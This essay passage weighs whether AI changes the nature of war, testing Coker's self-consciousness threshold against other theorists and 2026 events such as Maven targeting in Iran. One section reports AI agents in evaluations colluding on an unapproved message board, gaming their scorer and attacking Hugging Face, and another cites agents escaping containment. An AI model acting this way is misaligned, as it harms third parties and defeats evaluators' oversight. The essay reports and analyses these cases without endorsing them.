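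*Why War?* contains another line that is in tension with the threshold. Swanson quotes Coker as saying that the "right" to be killed only by a fellow human may be the most basic human right we claim. That human can be thousands of miles away, launching a missile. If Coker meant this seriously, an autonomous weapon that selects whom to kill already takes something human away from war, even though it is not self-conscious.

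### If "human" is an unfinished project

Early in the 2018 article, Coker quotes the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the idea that humanity has a fixed nature. For Rorty, "human" names "a fuzzy but promising project rather than an essence". Coker agrees and calls us a work in progress. He then spends the rest of the article on whether war will remain human, a question that is hard to understand if "human" has no settled meaning.

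In *Why War?* (2021), Coker sounds much less like Rorty. Van den Dungen quotes him as writing that "Humans are inescapably violent" and that "War is what makes us human". The second statement is circular when combined with his claim that war is the human thing, because war and humanity are then defined by each other. Swanson notes that Coker also allows, near the end of the book, that we may see the end of war one day. Hurst summarizes the book's conclusion as a forecast that war will not end until it has exhausted its evolutionary possibilities, and so is likely to remain the human thing "well into the future". This is weaker than Coker's 2019 claim, because it is a forecast of how long war will probably stay human, with no condition for when it would stop being human.

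The most sensible way to reconcile these statements is to read "human" historically. War is human because people invented it, told stories about it and died in it for reasons of their own, and it changes as they change. This reading doesn't require a fixed human essence, so a soldier with a chip in her brain would still be fighting a human war, much as a cavalryman was. It also explains how Coker could expect war to keep changing without expecting it to stop being human.

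But this reading makes the threshold less sharp than it looks. A self-conscious machine might have learned everything it knew from human beings, including the *Iliad*, and be willing to be destroyed for the town where its builders lived. Its arrival on the battlefield would end the human phase of war on a strict definition of "human", but on Rorty's definition people would have to decide whether the machine had joined the project, and some might well say it had.

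## Where other theorists disagree with Coker

### What stays the same in war

Coker thought war remains the same activity over time because people suffer in it and are willing to die in it. In a 2017 article, Frank Hoffman instead expects "politically directed violence" to be war's most lasting feature, even if machines take part at every level, and he expects friction to last too. Neither requires anyone to be willing to die. A government could send robots to fight for its own purposes, and they could still meet an enemy who did something nobody had planned for. Hoffman quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who argues that no amount of computing power can anticipate an enemy's capacity to adapt. This is a good reason to expect friction to continue even without human tiredness or fear.

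Hoffman is less sure about political direction than he first appears. In the same article he says that autonomy will change the nature of war "in several ways", partly by weakening political control over the response to very fast attacks. He went a little further in his 2019 abstract for the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, where he calls war's nature "largely enduring" but "not immutable" and suggests that machine calculation may one day deserve recognition as a new element in war. Coker would probably have objected that a machine that calculates brilliantly adds competence to war but does not experience it.

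Political direction of war also assumes that a state controls its own weapons. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, doubts that it still does. She directs the technology centre at Ifri, a French institute of international relations. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks the company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. But the people who ran the company had their own reasons, so such a veto weakens the state without making war less political.

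A war in which one side risks only machines should test whether Hoffman or Coker is right. On 13 April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine's army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. On Hoffman's view this is plainly war, because it had a purpose and an enemy, and plenty could have gone wrong. It fits Coker's view less easily, because the attackers sacrificed nobody there. De Roucy-Rochegonde shares Coker's unease. She cites Albert Camus for the idea that only someone prepared to die may kill, and argues that soldiers facing robots would lose this equality of risk.

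Coker could answer that sacrifice belongs to a war as a whole and not to each fight within it. Ukrainians were risking their lives all along the front, and using robots spared some of them that risk on one day. That answer fails for a distant power that sends only machines and risks nobody, in a campaign Hoffman would still call a war.

Jon Lindsay, an American scholar of military technology, unexpectedly supports Coker on this point. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) points out that robots let a state kill without its own soldiers dying. Lindsay thinks war settles disputes partly because the losses each side accepts reveal how much it cares. A state that sends only robots has "no skin in the game", and its enemy may conclude that it doesn't care very much. If Lindsay is right, sacrifice serves a political purpose as well as making war sacred, and Hoffman's politically directed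 violence may achieve little without it.

Coker also suspected that risk-free war was largely an illusion. Hoffman quotes a warning from Coker's *Humane Warfare* (2001) that leaders may become "so intoxicated by the idea of precise, risk-free warfare" that they believe what they want to. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives the warning some support. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nine months later Iran was still striking American forces in the region. President Trump and his vice-president had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats. The campaign is only a weak test of Hoffman's expectation that robots would make long wars easier to sustain, because Americans were still within Iran's reach.

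De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that people have been looking for the nature of war in the wrong place. She says war changes when the people who wage it change, and she concludes that it is undergoing a metamorphosis because AI is already wearing away their judgement, sense of responsibility and will. This is close to Coker's fear in 2023 that we would begin to think like computers, but he expected many years to pass before war's nature changed. The evidence so far favours his caution. She cites studies in which regular users of satellite navigation made less use of the part of the brain that stores spatial memory, but these are weak evidence that AI erodes a soldier's conscience.

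### Decisions by minds unlike ours

Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, thinks AI changes part of war's nature. He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that war would long remain emotional, uncertain and "something that is done by humans and to humans", but that AI could take over decisions about killing, which only biological minds had made until then. A machine might first replace a fighter pilot, and a later system might connect hundreds of such local fights and decide when to call up the reserves. Payne thought there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere above that level where people became involved, but admitted that nobody knew quite where.

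None of this requires a self-aware machine, and it may not require a machine at all. Payne described a war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, that as far as he knew involved no computers. The human players imagined that autonomous systems were advising the leaders on both sides of an East Asian crisis. Each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines and would escalate sooner, so each hurried to escalate first.

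Payne has since tested real AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he restates his view that they lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement, "for better and for worse", and puts three leading language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons and 76 per cent involved threats of strategic nuclear attack. After an enemy strike, the models tried to de-escalate only 18 per cent of the time. They treated nuclear weapons as one more instrument and showed little sign of the taboo that has restrained governments since 1945.

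The result fits Payne's argument well, although the models were playing a game, and people also do things in games that they would never do in office. Presidents dread nuclear war partly because they have bodies and families, and a system without that dread may choose differently even when it reasons well.

Coker could accept nearly all of this. He would say that the models had competence without comprehension, and that a war they helped to run would still be a human war, fought for human reasons. He and Payne disagree about whether decision-making belongs to war's nature. Clausewitz's account favours Payne, because it makes the commander's creative spirit part of the trinity. Coker cared more about why people fight than about who decides how, so he could accept a machine planning the whole campaign as long as people chose to go to war.

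Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect existing AI to influence governments' decisions to use force in two ways. Most often it would advise the people making the decision. But an automated self-defence system might respond to a cyberattack or a hostile drone with an act that starts a war, and the only human decision would have been to install the system.

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Ares Compagnoni (2023) divides Coker's threshold into two, machine superintelligence (being far better than people at almost every intellectual task) and machine consciousness. He keeps Clausewitz's definition of war as organised violence for political aims and asks what would happen to the trinity.

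A superintelligent machine would face very little friction. Compagnoni compares it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows everything about the present and can therefore calculate the future. He concedes that no real machine could know that much, because in war tiny errors grow into large ones. Even so, chance would affect such a machine far less than it affects a general. Policy might matter less as well. If each side knows that the other's machine will attack without pause, neither can safely pause, and governments have little control once the fighting starts. Chance and policy, two parts of Clausewitz's trinity, could therefore almost disappear from war even while the machines remained unconscious and obeyed human orders.

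Surprisingly, passion might survive best. Compagnoni imagines a conscious machine that values itself so highly that it sees any human activity as a threat and lives in permanent fear. He also imagines two machine commanders that calculate how a battle would end and then each destroy their own forces accordingly. This takes Clausewitz's war by algebra to its conclusion, except that the forces are still destroyed.

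Compagnoni shows more clearly than Payne how Coker's threshold could miss a change in war's nature. But he agrees with Coker that a machine needs a purpose it has freely chosen to be a party to a war, and he ties purpose to consciousness. If a machine without such a purpose turned violent, he would call the result "an unnatural disaster". He adds that even a conscious machine might not wage war on us, just as we don't wage war on apes or cats.

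### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents carried out a harmful attack that no person had ordered. OpenAI was testing them on hacking challenges called ExploitGym, some of which were apparently impossible. The agents wrote to one another on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of what they wrote was about tricking the program that scored their answers. Agents also used the board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days and targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

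Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents' actions were not war under any of the disputed definitions. Clausewitz's definition requires an attempt to impose one's will, and the agents weren't trying to make Hugging Face do anything. They were more like students who break into an office to find the marking scheme. They used no physical violence, represented no political community, and risked nothing that Coker would have recognised as sacrifice.

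The attack still matters to the argument about thresholds. People set the challenges and built the scorer, so the agents' goal was partly a human one, but the agents found the method and the target themselves. This explanation holds whether or not they were conscious. Agents assigned to defend a military network might likewise break into a neutral country's computers, and the neutral government could not easily tell the intrusion from an attack.

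Erskine and Miller wrote in January 2026 that the danger was people ceding responsibility to systems that only imitate judgement, rather than AI systems escaping human control. Their point about responsibility still looks right, but their dismissal of escape looked weaker by September, when Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee to keep agents inside their testing environments.

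### Whether machines can command

Some theorists doubt that machines will ever be good enough at war for any of this to matter much. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command depends on a kind of reasoning that machine learning cannot do. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from many past cases, whereas command requires abduction, which means guessing the best explanation for a few odd facts. Suppose a patrol finds the enemy's camp empty. A program might report that an empty camp has usually meant a retreat, but a good officer might notice that the enemy is still guarding the only bridge and suspect a trap. Hunter and Bowen say that one kind of logic can't replace the other, so more data and faster computers won't help.

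Hunter and Bowen name undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI, meaning that some well-defined problems have no procedure that solves every case. They cite work suggesting that even a card game, *Magic: The Gathering*, is complicated enough to contain such problems. But generals can't solve them either. As Compagnoni notes, human commanders make decisions that are merely good enough, and a machine could do the same.

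Lindsay's doubts concern institutions more than logic. He describes modern AI as automated prediction, which needs plenty of good data and people who agree on what they want. A program can forecast rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Companies can often supply both the data and the agreement, but war is rare and full of deception, and even people on the same side argue about its aims. Lindsay adds that if AI makes war faster and more changeable, AI will undermine one of the conditions it needs to work.

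Lindsay also revived an objection from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed. Lindsay therefore expected AI to do best in the bureaucratic parts of war, such as logistics and intelligence analysis. He thought armies of fully autonomous robots might be "simply impossible".

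Military writers still express similar doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, a major in the Italian army, looks at COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts plans for a commander's staff. Gallitelli draws on Clausewitz to warn against relying too heavily on what an algorithm can measure. An article on the Australian defence site The Forge calls the belief that AI will replace generals detached from the complex nature of warfare.

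By late 2026 some of the claims made in 2023 had become harder to defend. Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction", and Hunter and Bowen used almost the same words. Language models can now play both sides of a nuclear crisis, which requires estimating what a rival intends and how hard it will fight. In 2021 Payne had listed those same questions as ones that machines struggle with, and had expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his life. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days to learn about a scorer whose workings they couldn't see. That involves guessing at causes and checking the guesses, which looks a lot like abduction.

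But a computer network suited them because it gives the quick and fairly clear feedback that Lindsay argues machines need, and a battlefield usually doesn't. So the claim that machines cannot reason as command demands now looks wrong, or at least far too strong, but the claim that war is an unusually bad setting for machine reasoning has held up much better.

Whether Coker was right in 2018 that thinking machines were "a long way off" also depends on what "thinking" means. If thinking for oneself means finding one's own way to a goal, machines could do it within eight years. If it means self-consciousness, which is what Coker says scientists mean by the Singularity, nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether machines can think. If the sceptics had been right, his conclusion would have been safer, because war would have stayed human for lack of any alternative. His threshold is much harder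 to defend when machines are capable but may have no inner life.

### Maven in Iran

The use of AI in targeting during the Iran war is well documented. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. O'Connor reports that it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

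President Trump ordered the campaign, and a person still formally decided on each strike. It is hard to know how meaningful those decisions were. By de Roucy-Rochegonde's figures, the attackers hit over 900 targets in the first twelve hours, which is more than one a minute. Many officers can work at once, so we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on a target. But with an earlier Israeli system called Lavender, operators had well under a minute or so to approve each one. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

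On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports 168 dead, most of them schoolgirls, while a UN mission counted 157. Amnesty International blamed out-of-date intelligence, which no AI program had flagged. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

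Minab supports Lindsay's argument about data, and the war as a whole supports his argument about judgement. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems exist mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, and he thinks leaders have confused more strikes with victory. Coker had made much the same complaint when he called American military culture "a-strategic".

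Maven poses a difficulty for Coker's argument because nobody gave it the authority to kill. He worried about people handing that authority to machines, and seems to have pictured them doing so deliberately. It can also pass to a machine informally, when officers approve whatever appears on the screen because they have no time to do anything else.

De Roucy-Rochegonde asks who should answer for the deaths at Minab, and lists the operator, the algorithm, the engineer who trained the model and whoever supplied the outdated data. She sees a gap in responsibility, but governments could fill much of it if they wanted to. Hudson complains that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm, and people could write one.
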